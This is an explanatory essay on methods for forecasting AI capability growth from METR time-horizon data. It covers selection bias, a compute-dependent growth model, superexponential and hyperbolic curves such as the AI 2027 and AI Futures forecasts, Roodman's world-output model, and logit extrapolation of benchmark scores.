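o4-mini and GPT-5.2 each improved on the previous record by a little over a third. Because one took seven months to arrive and the other took one, the growth rates differ by a factor of seven. Treating each row as equally informative also gives the wrong average. The six rates have a mean of 2.5 doublings a year, but the horizon actually grew at 1.8 a year over the 17 months. Over a two-year forecast that mistake multiplies the answer by about 2.6. Weighting each rate by the length of its gap removes the problem,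 and gives the drift method again.

Keeping only record-setting models adds a bias because, when releases are close together, many models whose horizons are underestimated never enter the series. If a sixth model in the invented series came out one month after the fifth and growth continued at 2.6 doublings a year, its true horizon would be 423 minutes. A measurement 20% too high, at 508 minutes, would give a new growth rate of 5.8 doublings a year. Projecting that latest rate would raise the forecast for year 4 from 223 hours to about 17,700, and projecting the average rate would raise it from 147 hours to 216. A measurement 20% too low, at 338 minutes, would be below the previous record of 364, so the model would be left out and nobody would calculate a growth rate from it.

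The same selection can raise the record even when capability has not improved. If ten equally capable models each had a measurement error of half a doubling, the best score among them would on average be about 0.8 doublings, or around 70%, above the true value. When real growth is fast and releases are steady, this bias stays roughly constant and has little effect on the long-run slope. The bias grows if error bars widen, as METR's have, or if companies release models more often, and part of it then looks like faster growth.

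Records can also be missing from a series. METR warns that its page is not a complete list of the most capable models, and it has listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent releases without a horizon. A missing record in the middle of a series combines two gains into one, which leaves the average growth rate unchanged but makes any change in that rate harder to see. A missing record at the end is worse because the average depends on the last observation.

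Growth rates between records leave out the time since the last record, which is also evidence. If a year passed after the fifth invented model without a better one, the horizon would have grown 4.6 doublings in three years, or 1.5 a year, but the drift method would still give 2.3.

### A growth rate that depends on computing power

An average of past growth rates does not explain why the rate should continue. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) offer an explanation in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They argue that the time horizon grows in proportion to the computing power ("compute") that companies spend on research and development, so if the growth of compute halves, the growth of the horizon also halves.

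Their model has four quantities. *Y* is the 50% time horizon, *C* is the compute used to train models and *E* is the compute used for research experiments. *A* measures the quality of the algorithms, so that doubling *A* is as good as doubling the training compute. The horizon depends only on the product of *A* and *C*, which is called effective compute:

$$Y = F(AC)$$

Whitfill and colleagues leave the function *F* open, apart from requiring it to be smooth. Taking logs and differentiating with respect to time turns this into a statement about growth rates:

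$$g_Y = \gamma\,(g_C + g_A)$$

Each *g* is the growth rate of the quantity in its subscript, and γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%.

Algorithms improve through experiments. Whitfill and colleagues borrow an equation from the economics of innovation, in which $\lambda$ and $\phi$ are positive constants:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\phi} E^{\lambda}$$

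Dividing both sides by *A* shows that the growth rate of *A* is proportional to $E^\lambda / A^\phi$. More experimental compute raises it, and better algorithms lower it, because the easy ideas have gone. The growth rate settles down when these two effects balance, which happens when $\lambda g_E = \phi\,g_A$, so that

$$g_A = \frac{\lambda}{\phi}\,g_E$$

Whitfill and colleagues estimate that, at the current growth rate of compute, the system gets halfway to this balance within months, so they ignore the transition.

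They also assume that training and experiments keep constant shares of all research and development compute. Then *C*, *E* and their total all grow at the same rate, $g_R$, and the equations combine into

$$g_Y = \gamma\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\phi}\right) g_R$$

Nothing so far requires γ to be constant, so they argue for that from historical data. The horizon grew at a steady rate from 2019 to 2025, and as far as they can tell, compute did too. If $g_Y$ and $g_R$ were both constant, γ must have been constant too, which means that *F* is a power law (the horizon is proportional to effective compute raised to the power γ). If *F* remains a power law, the horizon's growth rate will stay proportional to that of compute.

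The historical trends alone cannot support this argument, because any two quantities that grow at steady rates have a constant ratio of growth rates, whether or not one causes the other. Regressions between trending series also often show relationships that don't exist. Whitfill and colleagues therefore looked for evidence that does not involve time.

### The test on open models

If γ is constant, the log of the horizon should rise in a straight line with the log of compute among models built with the same algorithms. The Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families provide a test because each includes models of several sizes trained with nearly the same methods. The team inferred the Qwen models' horizons from benchmark scores. They ran the Llama models on METR's own tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does.

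They fitted a single slope to 30 data points, with a separate starting level for each combination of model family and benchmark. The line accounted for 90.6% of the variation within those combinations. The largest models fell somewhat below it, possibly because all the Llama models trained on the same text, so the largest had too little data for its size. Replacing each model's actual compute with the smallest amount that could have reached the same training loss raised that share to 94.9%. The estimated γ was about 0.45, so ten times the compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long.

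The fit covers about four orders of magnitude of compute and is decent support for a power law in that range. Whitfill and colleagues do not call it decisive, since it comes from only two families and the line still bends a little. It also tests only half of the model, because varying compute with the algorithms fixed does not show whether more experimental compute produces better algorithms. By their estimates, algorithmic progress supplies nearly half of the growth in effective compute. They estimate this progress at 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval from about 2-fold to 37-fold.

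### The projected delay

Whitfill and colleagues forecast horizon growth by multiplying the projected growth of compute by the past ratio of horizon growth to compute growth. They estimate the ratio from OpenAI alone, the company with the most data on both. They take OpenAI's past research compute from its tax filings and Epoch AI, and its future compute from the company's spending projections to 2030, which *The Information* reported in September 2025. The resulting compute grows at about the historical rate until 2028 and more slowly after that. After 2030, they assume it keeps growing at the 2029–2030 rate.

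On this path, AI reaches a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, AI reaches it seven years later than on the simple trend.

The delay is longer at 80% because it grows with the distance between the slowdown and the milestone. Suppose the old trend would reach a milestone at date *T*, and at an earlier date *S* growth falls to a fraction *f* of its former rate. The remaining distance then takes 1/*f* times as long to cover:

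$$\text{delay} = (T - S)\left(\frac{1}{f} - 1\right)$$

If the growth rate halves, a milestone due one year after the slowdown comes one year late, and one due four years after it comes four years late. The 80% horizon is two or more doublings behind the 50% horizon, so a slowdown delays it longer in reaching the same length. In the invented series, halving the average growth rate right after the last model cuts the forecast for year 4 from 147 hours to 30.

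Whitfill and colleagues also tried a version in which γ falls as compute grows, as the bend in their data suggests. It fits a little better (97.2%) and lengthens the delays. The one-week horizon at 50% reliability comes seven years late, compared with two in the main version. They conclude that if returns to compute are diminishing, the main results are a lower bound on the delay.

### The model against the 2026 measurements

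On OpenAI's projected path, the model gives roughly the old doubling time until 2028. Measurements published in 2026 showed faster growth. METR's new suite gave a doubling time of 196 days over the whole period, 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024. Newsroom America described the pace on METR's plot before the November update as a doubling every four months.

For the model to match these figures, compute growth would also have had to speed up. Whitfill and colleagues noticed that OpenAI's compute and time horizon had grown at nearly the same rate, about 3.6-fold a year at a 196-day doubling time. Compute would need to grow about 7-fold a year to match a 131-day doubling time, and 17-fold to match an 89-day one. But their own compute series looks like a straight line on a log plot through 2025. Part of the speed-up in the horizon could be measurement error, which a short window greatly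 magnifies. If most of the speed-up is real, the constant growth rate they assumed in deriving the power law does not hold for the most recent years.

One explanation is that companies changed how they use compute. Epoch AI found acceleration on three metrics, mostly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. That makes these fields well suited to reinforcement learning, in which an AI system practices tasks and training rewards its successes. Moving compute into a method that works better raises *A* without any increase in the growth of experimental compute, which the model does not allow for. The gain could be temporary. A company can quickly raise reinforcement learning from 1% of its compute to 10%, but once the share is large, reinforcement learning compute can grow only about as fast as total compute.

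Another objection is that Whitfill and colleagues leave out labor, assuming that experimental compute is the only input to better algorithms. They acknowledge that this is contestable and that it rules out a *software-only singularity*, a runaway process in which AI improves its own algorithms without more hardware. In an appendix they add human researchers, whose number at OpenAI had been growing 1.6-fold a year. Halving the growth of compute then still cuts the growth of the horizon by about 45%, compared with 50% without them.

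But it is small only because the number of human staff grows slowly. Under their formula, if research labor, now including AI systems, grows fourfold a year while the growth of compute falls from 3.6-fold a year to half that rate on the log scale, the growth of the horizon falls by only about 13%. If labor grew sixfold a year, the horizon's growth would not slow at all. These results depend on the formula's assumption that labor can partly replace compute. If researchers have plenty of ideas but are waiting for machines to test them on, extra AI labor adds little, and the original model is more accurate.

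There is little evidence on this from inside AI companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Newsroom America reported that METR had found a possible twofold speedup. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, and researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to interpret the evidence they had seen. If the factor of two applied only to algorithmic progress, a doubling time of 196 days would fall to about 136 under the equation $g_Y = \gamma(g_C + g_A)$. Such a speedup could not explain the faster growth METR measured in 2024 and 2025, before the period of the assessment, but it could offset some of a later slowdown in compute growth.

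The assumption that training and experiments take constant shares of compute is also doubtful. Whitfill and colleagues show that dropping it introduces no error if training and experimental compute grow at the same rate, or if experiments' share of compute is $\lambda/\phi$ times training's share. They call both conditions plausible. But elsewhere they take training to be a tenth of the total, so the second condition would require $\lambda/\phi$ to be 9, while the value in their labor appendix is 0.95. The result therefore depends on equal growth rates, and a company that moved compute between experiments and training runs would break the proportionality.

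The seven-year delay depends heavily on the growth rate before the slowdown. In early 2026 the 80% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 was a little over an hour, about seven doublings short of a working month of 167 hours. If the horizon doubled every 196 days, it would reach a working month around the end of 2029, well after the projected slowdown in compute begins, and the delay would be long. If it doubled every 89 days, it would reach a working month in late 2027, before the slowdown, and there would be no delay.

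## Acceleration and forecasts that reach infinity

METR's estimated doubling time is shorter when it is based only on recent models. If this shortening is real and continues, forecasters should not extrapolate a constant growth rate and need a rule for how the rate will rise. They use several such rules, all of which produce curves that bend upward on a log plot. Some of these curves reach infinity on a definite date, which mathematicians call a *finite-time singularity*.

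### Four rules for a rising growth rate

In the formulas below, *L* is the number of doublings since the first model and *t* is the time in years.

A *quadratic in logs* assumes constant acceleration. The growth rate starts at *g* and rises by the same amount, *a*, every year:

$$L = g\,t + \tfrac{1}{2}\,a\,t^2$$

The invented series follows this rule with *g* = 1.9 and *a* = 0.4. A quadratic has a turning point, which causes problems outside the data. Extended backward, the invented series reaches a minimum horizon of 39 seconds nearly five years before the first model, with longer horizons at earlier dates. If *a* is negative, the turning point lies in the future, and the horizon peaks and then shrinks, which a frontier series cannot do.

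A *double exponential* assumes that the growth rate rises by a constant percentage, so that the growth rate itself grows exponentially at rate *k*:

$$L = \frac{g}{k}\left(e^{kt} - 1\right)$$

Most AI forecasts use *shrinking doubling times*. The first doubling takes time *T*, and each later one takes *r* times as long as the one before, where *r* is less than 1. If *r* is 0.9, each doubling takes 10% less time than the last.

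A *hyperbola* divides a constant *C* by a power of the time remaining until some date $t_c$:

$$H = \frac{C}{(t_c - t)^m}$$

As *t* approaches $t_c$ the denominator goes to zero and the horizon goes to infinity.

### Which rules reach infinity

With shrinking doubling times, the first *n* doublings take

$$T + Tr + Tr^2 + \dots + Tr^{n-1} = T\,\frac{1 - r^n}{1 - r}$$

As *n* grows, $r^n$ shrinks toward zero, so the total never exceeds

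$$t_c = \frac{T}{1-r}$$

The horizon therefore passes every finite length before $t_c$. If the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings take five years in total.

Solving the sum for *n* shows that this rule and the hyperbola are the same curve. After a time *t*, the horizon is

$$H = H_0\left(\frac{t_c}{t_c - t}\right)^{m}, \qquad m = \frac{\ln 2}{\ln (1/r)}$$

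A third way to describe this growth is that the doubling time falls linearly with calendar time. A doubling that begins at time *t* takes $T(1 - t/t_c)$, which reaches zero at $t_c$. "Each doubling takes 10% less time" is therefore the same assumption as "the doubling time will reach zero," though it sounds milder.

The quadratic and the double exponential never reach infinity in finite time. The *n*th doubling time shrinks roughly like 1/√*n* under constant acceleration and roughly like 1/*n* under a double exponential. In both cases the total time grows without limit as doublings accumulate, though very slowly under the double exponential. A singularity requires doubling times to shrink faster than 1/*n*, as they do when each is a fixed fraction of the one before.

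### The rules applied to the invented series

The growth rates in the invented series correspond to doubling times of 6.0, 5.5, 5.0 and 4.6 months. Each row of the table continues a different pattern in the growth rates or the doubling times.

| What the forecaster continues | Horizon at year 4 | Horizon at year 6 | Infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant growth rate of 2.3 | 147 hours | 3,600 hours | never |
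| Constant acceleration of 0.4 | 446 hours | 99,000 hours | never |
| Growth rate rising 9% every six months | 550 hours | 330,000 hours | never |
| Doubling time falling 0.38 months every six months | 610 hours | 2.3 million hours | 6 years after the last point |
| Each doubling taking 7.5% less time | 860 hours | 190 million hours | 4 years 8 months after the last point |

The last two rows use the same kind of forecast and differ only in how the forecaster estimates the fall in the doubling time. The fourth row continues the most recent drop, from 5.0 to 4.6 months. The other row uses the average drop, which gives a horizon of about 830 hours at year 4 and an infinite horizon after five years.

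The data are not precise enough to distinguish these rows. The five points come from a quadratic, yet the curve in the last row passes within 3% of all of them, a gap far smaller than METR's measurement error. The four accelerating forecasts are within a factor of two of each other at year 4 but differ by a factor of about 2,000 by year 6.

One bad measurement also changes this forecast more than it changed the straight-line forecast. Correcting the last horizon to 243 minutes lowers the fitted quadratic's prediction for year 4 from 446 hours to 36. The acceleration becomes negative, the singularity disappears, and the predicted horizon peaks about seven years after the last model.

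### The AI 2027 model

The best-known forecast of this type is the *Timelines Forecast* that accompanied *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in April 2025. The *Timelines Forecast* estimates when AI will become a "superhuman coder", able to do the coding work of an AI company's best engineer at 30 times the speed. The simpler of its two methods extends the trend in METR's 80% time horizon until it reaches the length that a superhuman coder would need. One of its two main forecasters put that length at 1.5 months, and the other put it at ten years.

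The calculation starts from a horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months. It gives about 45% probability to a superexponential curve, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The model then adds a speed-up from AI helping with research, so even its "exponential" case grows faster than exponentially in calendar time.

The forecast described the superexponential rule in words. titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist, turned it into an equation in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon reaches infinity after 4.5/0.1 = 45 months, before the end of 2029. For any later date the equation returns a complex number. The model stops using the curve once the horizon reaches the required length, so the complex values never enter the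 forecast, but the nearby point where the curve becomes infinite still makes the forecast dates earlier.

The singularity date depends on only two numbers, the initial doubling time and the percentage by which each successive doubling time shrinks. The forecasters gave the initial doubling time an 80% interval of 2.5 to 9 months, so the forecast reaches infinity between 25 and 90 months after the start. They gave no uncertainty for the 10% reduction, although the forecast would reach infinity at 56 months with a reduction of 8% and at 30 months with a reduction of 15%.

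#### The starting horizon

The starting horizon does not appear in the formula for $t_c$. titotal called this absurd, since a model could begin with a horizon of one nanosecond and still reach any target by 2029. A Reddit user had run the published simulation with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes. The most likely date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026, and the median was 2035.

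The forecasters replied that nobody should change the starting horizon without also changing the doubling time. They argued that the ease of a doubling depends on how capable the AI already is, so a far shorter horizon would also double far more slowly. The arithmetic supports them. Going from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds takes about 36 halvings. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the doubling time at 15 nanoseconds would be about 16 years, and the horizon would reach infinity in about 163 years instead of under four.

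This reply saves the curve, but it also shows that the forecast depends on the current doubling time. For a given reduction, the time until the curve reaches infinity is a fixed multiple of the current doubling time, in this case ten. An estimate of four months gives 40 months, and an estimate of five and a half gives 55. The current doubling time has to be estimated from a short window of recent models, where measurement noise is largest.

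#### The choice of curve

titotal also fitted two curves to METR's data, each with three adjustable numbers. One used shrinking doubling times, with an 8.4% reduction. The other, "quadexp," put a quadratic in the exponent. The difference in fit was negligible, but the first gives an infinite horizon by 2030 and the second gives a few months. titotal then drew six curves that someone could defend with plausible arguments about which data to trust. Their dates for a superhuman coder ranged from under a year away to never. The AI 2027 authors agreed that many curves fit the past, and said the section would have been at home on their own blog.

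Results from the first ten months after publication could not have shown whether growth was exponential or superexponential either. From a 15-minute start, a constant 4.5-month doubling time gives an 80% horizon of 70 minutes after ten months, and the superexponential rule gives 78. Claude Opus 4.6, released about ten months after the forecast, had an 80% horizon of a little over an hour.

#### Corrections

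The authors paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. The most important was in the formula for how much AI speeds up research. In the code, research in 2022 went at about 0.6 times the normal speed, although the authors believed that AI had not slowed anyone down. Fixing this made the median date for a superhuman coder about nine months later. After all the corrections from critics and the authors themselves, one forecaster's median moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and the probability of arrival by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

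titotal also found that a widely shared graph of the AI 2027 curve did not come from the model. Its caption gave a 15% reduction per doubling where the model used 10%. The authors later found a coding error in it as well.

They kept the superexponential assumption. They said their thinking had been underdeveloped when they published, but that on reflection they should have given superexponential growth more weight than 45%. A May 2025 revision did add uncertainty about the size of the reduction.

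In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that quantitative measures had moved at about 65% of the pace the scenario predicted. They raised the estimate to about 75% in July 2026. This shortfall is small compared with the spread between titotal's six curves.

### Whether an infinite horizon makes sense

Unlike population or output, a time horizon can be infinite, because it is the task length at which an AI's success rate falls to a given threshold. If an AI could complete more than 80% of tasks at every length, its success rate would never fall to 80%, so its 80% horizon would be infinite without any physical quantity becoming infinite.

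The argument for superexponential growth adds that if such an AI will exist at some finite date, the horizon must go from a few hours to infinity in a finite time, which no exponential does. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which describes the successor to the AI 2027 model, uses this argument to favor a superexponential trend. The January note's METR author also expects the trend to become superexponential eventually.

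The same forecasters also argue that later doublings should be easier because they require fewer new skills. Going from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly takes specialized knowledge, while going from a thousand-year task to a two-thousand-year one would mostly take planning, splitting up work and noticing mistakes. An AI that has learned to do these things over months can probably do them over years. titotal doubted this because current models depend on large amounts of training data, and the internet has many tutorials for short tasks but few for year-long ones.

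There are several objections to the argument from infinity.

METR grades success against a fixed standard rather than against human performance, and people also fail more often on longer tasks. An AI that matched people would therefore not have an infinite horizon on this measure, as *AI 2027* acknowledged in its original text. By the same curve-fitting method, METR's own human testers have a 50% horizon of only 98 minutes, but their failures are a poor guide to human ability because METR says they often failed for irrelevant reasons.

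Small error rates also add up over long tasks. If an agent has a 1% chance per hour of making a mistake it cannot recover from, its chance of finishing drops below 80% after 22 hours. At an error rate of 0.1%, this takes 223 hours. Each tenfold cut in the error rate makes the horizon about ten times longer, and only a rate of zero makes it infinite. This objection is weaker if agents can recover from more of their mistakes, and an agent that checks its work has more chances to catch errors on a longer project.

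titotal questioned whether an infinite horizon means anything, because it would refer to tasks that a person could finish only with infinite time. The reply is that the horizon only has to exceed every length that a person could manage.

Even if the argument is correct, it is little help in forecasting the next few years, because the horizon could grow exponentially until shortly before the critical point and then jump. *AI 2027* itself said it was unclear how informative the argument was about the range of horizons in its forecast.

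#### A measure that has already blown up

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes replacing the fixed 50% bar with human performance. The human-relative horizon is the task length below which the AI succeeds more often than METR's human testers and above which it succeeds less often. Write each success curve as a straight line on the logistic scale, with intercept *α* and slope *β* per doubling of task length. The two lines cross at

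$$\log_2 H = \frac{\alpha_{\text{AI}} - \alpha_{\text{human}}}{\beta_{\text{human}} - \beta_{\text{AI}}}$$

Both slopes are negative because people and AIs both do worse on longer tasks. When the AI's slope equals the human slope, the denominator is zero and the horizon is infinite. On this definition, an infinite horizon requires only that the AI's reliability fall no faster than people's as tasks get longer, which is much easier to imagine than reliability that never falls.

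The measure doubled every 1.9 months, while the 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period. A hyperbola fitted before the results for Claude Opus 4.5 arrived reaches infinity on 2 September 2026.

After METR published its estimate for Opus 4.5, the post gave a recalculated human-relative horizon of 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years, up from 440 minutes for the previous model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The denominator, the difference between the model's slope and the human slope of −0.38, had shrunk from 0.20 to about 0.02 as the model's slope moved from −0.58 to −0.40.

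The horizon of 444 billion minutes for Opus 4.5 is almost all noise. If the model's slope had been −0.42, with the same intercept, the denominator would have doubled and the horizon would have been about 670,000 minutes. At −0.37 there would be no upper limit at all. The result depends just as much on the human line. According to the fitted curve, METR's testers succeed on about 22% of 16-hour tasks. If better-motivated people would succeed on 50%, the human-relative horizon of Opus 4.5 falls to 35.9 minutes, slightly below the 39.4 minutes of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The same assumption moves the date at which the hyperbola reaches infinity only to 28 December 2026.

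So a blow-up in a measure need not be absurd or important. Opus 4.5 had nearly caught up with a group of under-motivated testers on a curve METR had fitted to tasks of less than a day or so, and its 50% horizon was still under five hours. The author warned against over-interpreting the 444 billion figure and took it mainly as a reason to collect better human data.

### The AI Futures model

The December 2025 successor to the AI 2027 model forecasts an *Automated Coder*, an AI that can replace an AI company's entire coding staff. It still uses the shrinking rule, but applies it to growth in effective compute. Each doubling of the horizon takes a certain amount of this growth, and the next doubling takes *d* times as much. In METR's note, *d* is the "Doubling Difficulty Growth Factor." With *d* below 1, the horizon becomes infinite at a finite amount of effective compute, by the same geometric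 sum as before. With *d* equal to 1, growth is exponential in effective compute, and with *d* above 1 it is slower than exponential.

This improves on a rule tied to the calendar, because a slowdown in compute now delays the singularity. It also makes the forecast very sensitive to *d*. According to METR, changing *d* alone moves the date of the first Automated Coder between 2028 and 2050, and there is little data to set its value.

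A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose that effective compute keeps growing at a steady rate, that the 80% horizon is now one hour, and that the next doubling will take four months. The table gives the number of months until the horizon reaches one working year (2,000 hours) or three working years (6,000 hours).

| *d* | Months to a one-year horizon | Months to a three-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
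| 1.08 | 66 | 81 |
| 1 | 44 | 50 |
| 0.92 | 30 | 32 |
| 0.85 | 22 | 23 |

The project's central estimate of *d* was 0.92. At that value, tripling the required horizon delays the forecast arrival of an Automated Coder by less than three months, compared with more than six at *d* = 1. Under superexponential growth, the forecast therefore depends little on how long a horizon an Automated Coder requires. The harder choice is *d*, which the forecasters set partly by intuition about how much harder a four-month project is than a one-month project.

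The new model gave dates three to five years later than the AI 2027 model, mostly because of a change in how it modeled AI's contribution to research. Its developers say new evidence mattered less. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) then moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. Kokotajlo had cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and had cut the horizon needed from three years to one because he found Claude Opus 4.6 so impressive.

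By August 2026 the team was looking for alternatives to the time-horizon method. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) listed two "huge weaknesses" of the method: it is unclear whether any finite horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, and people disagree strongly about how superexponential the trend should be. The team now favored *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. They extrapolated uplift minus one, because an uplift of 1 means no speed-up, and assumed that this quantity doubles at a steady rate.

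#### Extrapolating the rise in uplift per ECI point

In November 2026 the project shortened its forecasts again. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) relied most on METR's estimate of a twofold speed-up at Anthropic, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration, and the team converted this into a speed-up of 1.7 times from AI alone. Less than three months earlier, even the team's most aggressive forecast had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%.

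They then used several simple extrapolations to estimate when a *Superhuman AI Researcher* would arrive, roughly the point at which a company would rather keep its automated researchers than the world's best human researchers. One extrapolation combines uplift with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Each extra ECI point now seems to multiply research uplift by more than it used to. To illustrate with invented numbers, a point might once have multiplied uplift by 1.02 and now multiply it by 1.05. The team extended the rise in this multiplier as a straight line and got a date of December 2027.

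This extrapolates acceleration. The multiplier per ECI point is a growth rate, with ECI taking the place of time, and a steadily rising growth rate gives roughly a quadratic in the log of uplift. The curve does not reach infinity, but it depends on the change in a growth rate, the quantity measurement error distorts most. The forecast also depends on what uplift was a year ago. The date is December 2027 if the speed-ups staff reported are accurate. If there was no meaningful automation 12 months earlier, all of the rise happened within a year and the date becomes July 2027.

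The team's other simple methods gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028, a much narrower range than the 2028 to 2050 that *d* alone can produce for the easier milestone. This agreement between methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because METR's assessment was the biggest influence on the team's overall forecasts and an error in it would bias them all together.

### Roodman's model of world output

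None of these forecasts fully accounts for how randomness affects self-reinforcing growth. The most careful attempt comes from economic history, where hyperbolas have often fit past data well but failed to predict later growth.

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to 2,000 years of world population and found that it reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. The date was meant as a joke, and it has now passed. Population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and then fell by half. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) reports a hyperbola that fits world output from the year 1 to 1973 with an R² of 0.9956 and reaches infinity in 1987. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* cites as evidence that population, output and several stock indices curve strongly upward on log plots. That curvature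 is evidence against an exponential, but a quadratic in the logarithm or a double exponential would also produce it.

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fitted a random version of the hyperbola to estimates of gross world product from 10,000 BCE to 2019. Without randomness, the equation is

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = s\,y^{1+B}$$

Dividing by *y* gives the growth rate, $s\,y^{B}$. Growth is exponential if *B* is zero. If *B* is positive, the growth rate rises with the size of the economy, and output reaches infinity at a finite date. Each doubling then takes $r = 2^{-B}$ times as long as the one before, as in the earlier curve with shrinking doubling times.

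Most earlier researchers fitted such a curve and treated each gap between the curve and the data as a separate error. Real shocks have lasting effects. A plague that shrinks the economy also slows its later growth, because growth depends on size. Roodman therefore put the randomness inside the equation:

$$dY = \left(sY^{1+B} + \delta Y\right)dt + \sigma\sqrt{Y \cdot Y^{1+B}}\;dW$$

Over a tiny interval *dt*, output *Y* changes by its expected growth, plus steady appreciation or minus steady depreciation at rate *δ*, plus a random shock. The term *dW* is a small random step that averages zero, and *σ* sets the size of the shocks. Each shock changes *Y* and therefore all later growth.

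The equation is easier to work with when written in terms of $X = Y^{-B}$, which goes to zero as *Y* goes to infinity. Without shocks or depreciation, *X* falls in a straight line, and the singularity occurs when it reaches zero. With shocks, *X* fluctuates as it falls, and the singularity occurs when it first reaches zero. Roodman could calculate the exact probability distribution of that date because of the particular form of the shock term. The drawback of this form is that *B* controls the size of the shocks as well as the growth.

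The best estimate of *B* was 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Without depreciation and shocks, each doubling of world output would take about 68% as long as the one before. Starting from actual output in 2019, the median date for output to reach infinity is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way.

*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) illustrates the model with 20 simulated histories that start in 10,000 BCE. One reaches infinity by 3000 BCE, and others still have not by 5000 CE. The historical series stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations, which Roodman considers a good fit.

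The model does less well at predicting data it was not fitted to. When it is fitted only to data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 is at the 95th percentile of its predictions. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, given the data before each date, and the four observations since 1990 were all low relative to its predictions. If the model were right, surprises would not come in runs like this. The industrial revolution was a bigger break than the model's shocks allow, and recent growth has been slower and steadier than it predicts.

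Roodman had hoped that randomness would make the singularity possible but not certain, but the fitted model puts the chance of no explosion at about 1 in 10<sup>69</sup>. Infinite output is impossible, so this figure is not a useful estimate for the real world. It depends on the model's equation, and the intervals cover random shocks and parameter uncertainty but not the chance that the equation has the wrong form. Roodman takes the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than standard theory suggests, and that growth could rise sharply, most plausibly because of AI, or collapse.

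Such a model is more useful when it is used to forecast events before the singularity. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, by a colleague of his, reports that Roodman's model gives a 50% chance of world growth reaching 30% a year by 2043. The post also explains why acceleration might have stopped. In plausible growth models where new ideas get harder to find, faster growth needs a growing population to find them. Growth can therefore accelerate as long as higher output leads to more people, but it need not accelerate once higher output stops doing so. Time-horizon forecasters can likewise give the date when the horizon reaches a working month or year, and identify the feedback that is supposed to keep shortening the doubling time.

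Roodman's method suits AI data in that it handles observations at uneven intervals. But it treats every deviation from the expected path as a real event that affects later growth. Much of the scatter in METR's data is measurement error, which doesn't affect later models, so a version of the method for time horizons would need a separate term for that error.

Even an ideal fit would leave the date of a singularity very uncertain. Roodman estimated *B* with a standard error of 0.05 from a series that covers 12,000 years and about 15 doublings. The AI Futures value of *d* = 0.92 corresponds to *B* = 0.12, so an equally precise estimate for time horizons would have a 95% interval from 0.02 to 0.22. If the current doubling time were exactly four months and effective compute kept growing steadily, time horizons would reach infinity between 28 months and 24 years from now.

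## Scores with a ceiling and S-shaped curves

Most benchmarks score an AI model by the percentage of tasks it solves, and a percentage cannot exceed 100. The growth rules covered so far can all pass that limit. Suppose the best scores on a benchmark in three successive years are 20%, 50% and 80%. A straight line through these scores reaches 110% in the fourth year. An exponential, fitted by taking logarithms of the same scores, reaches 172%.

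### The logit scale

The usual solution is to extrapolate the *logit*, which is the logarithm of the odds of success. For a success rate *p*,

$$\text{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

When a score rises from 20% to 50% to 80% in successive years, the odds rise from 0.2/0.8 = 1/4 to 1 to 4. They quadruple each year, so the logit rises by ln 4 ≈ 1.39 each year, from −1.39 to 0 to 1.39. If that continues, the odds will be 16 to 1 in the fourth year, a score of 16/17 or about 94%, and 64 to 1 in the fifth, a score of about 98%.

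The logit can take any value, so a straight line on this scale never gives a score below 0% or above 100%. Its inverse is the logistic function *σ* from METR's success curve. A straight line in logits is therefore an S-shaped curve, or *sigmoid*, in percentages. It rises fastest at 50% and flattens as it approaches 100%.

Different S-shaped curves that stay below 100% give different forecasts. Replacing the logistic function with a normal distribution gives 95% for the fourth year, and replacing it with a Cauchy distribution, which has much fatter tails, gives 89%. Some benchmarks also have a ceiling below 100%, because a few of the answers in their keys are wrong. If the ceiling is 95%, 1 − *p* in the logistic formula becomes 0.95 − *p*, and the forecast falls to 91%.

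The logit scale also magnifies noise near the ceiling. On a benchmark of 100 questions, a score of 50% has a standard error of 5 percentage points, or 0.2 in logits. At 98%, the standard error falls to 1.4 points but rises to 0.7 in logits, which is half of one year's progress in the example. A fit should therefore give scores near the ceiling less weight.

Scores of 0% and 100% have no logit. Newsroom America reported that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations for its November 2026 update, METR's staff judged none of the results useful. A forecaster can't extrapolate from that zero, even though METR's verbal grades for the newest models had risen from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" in a year.

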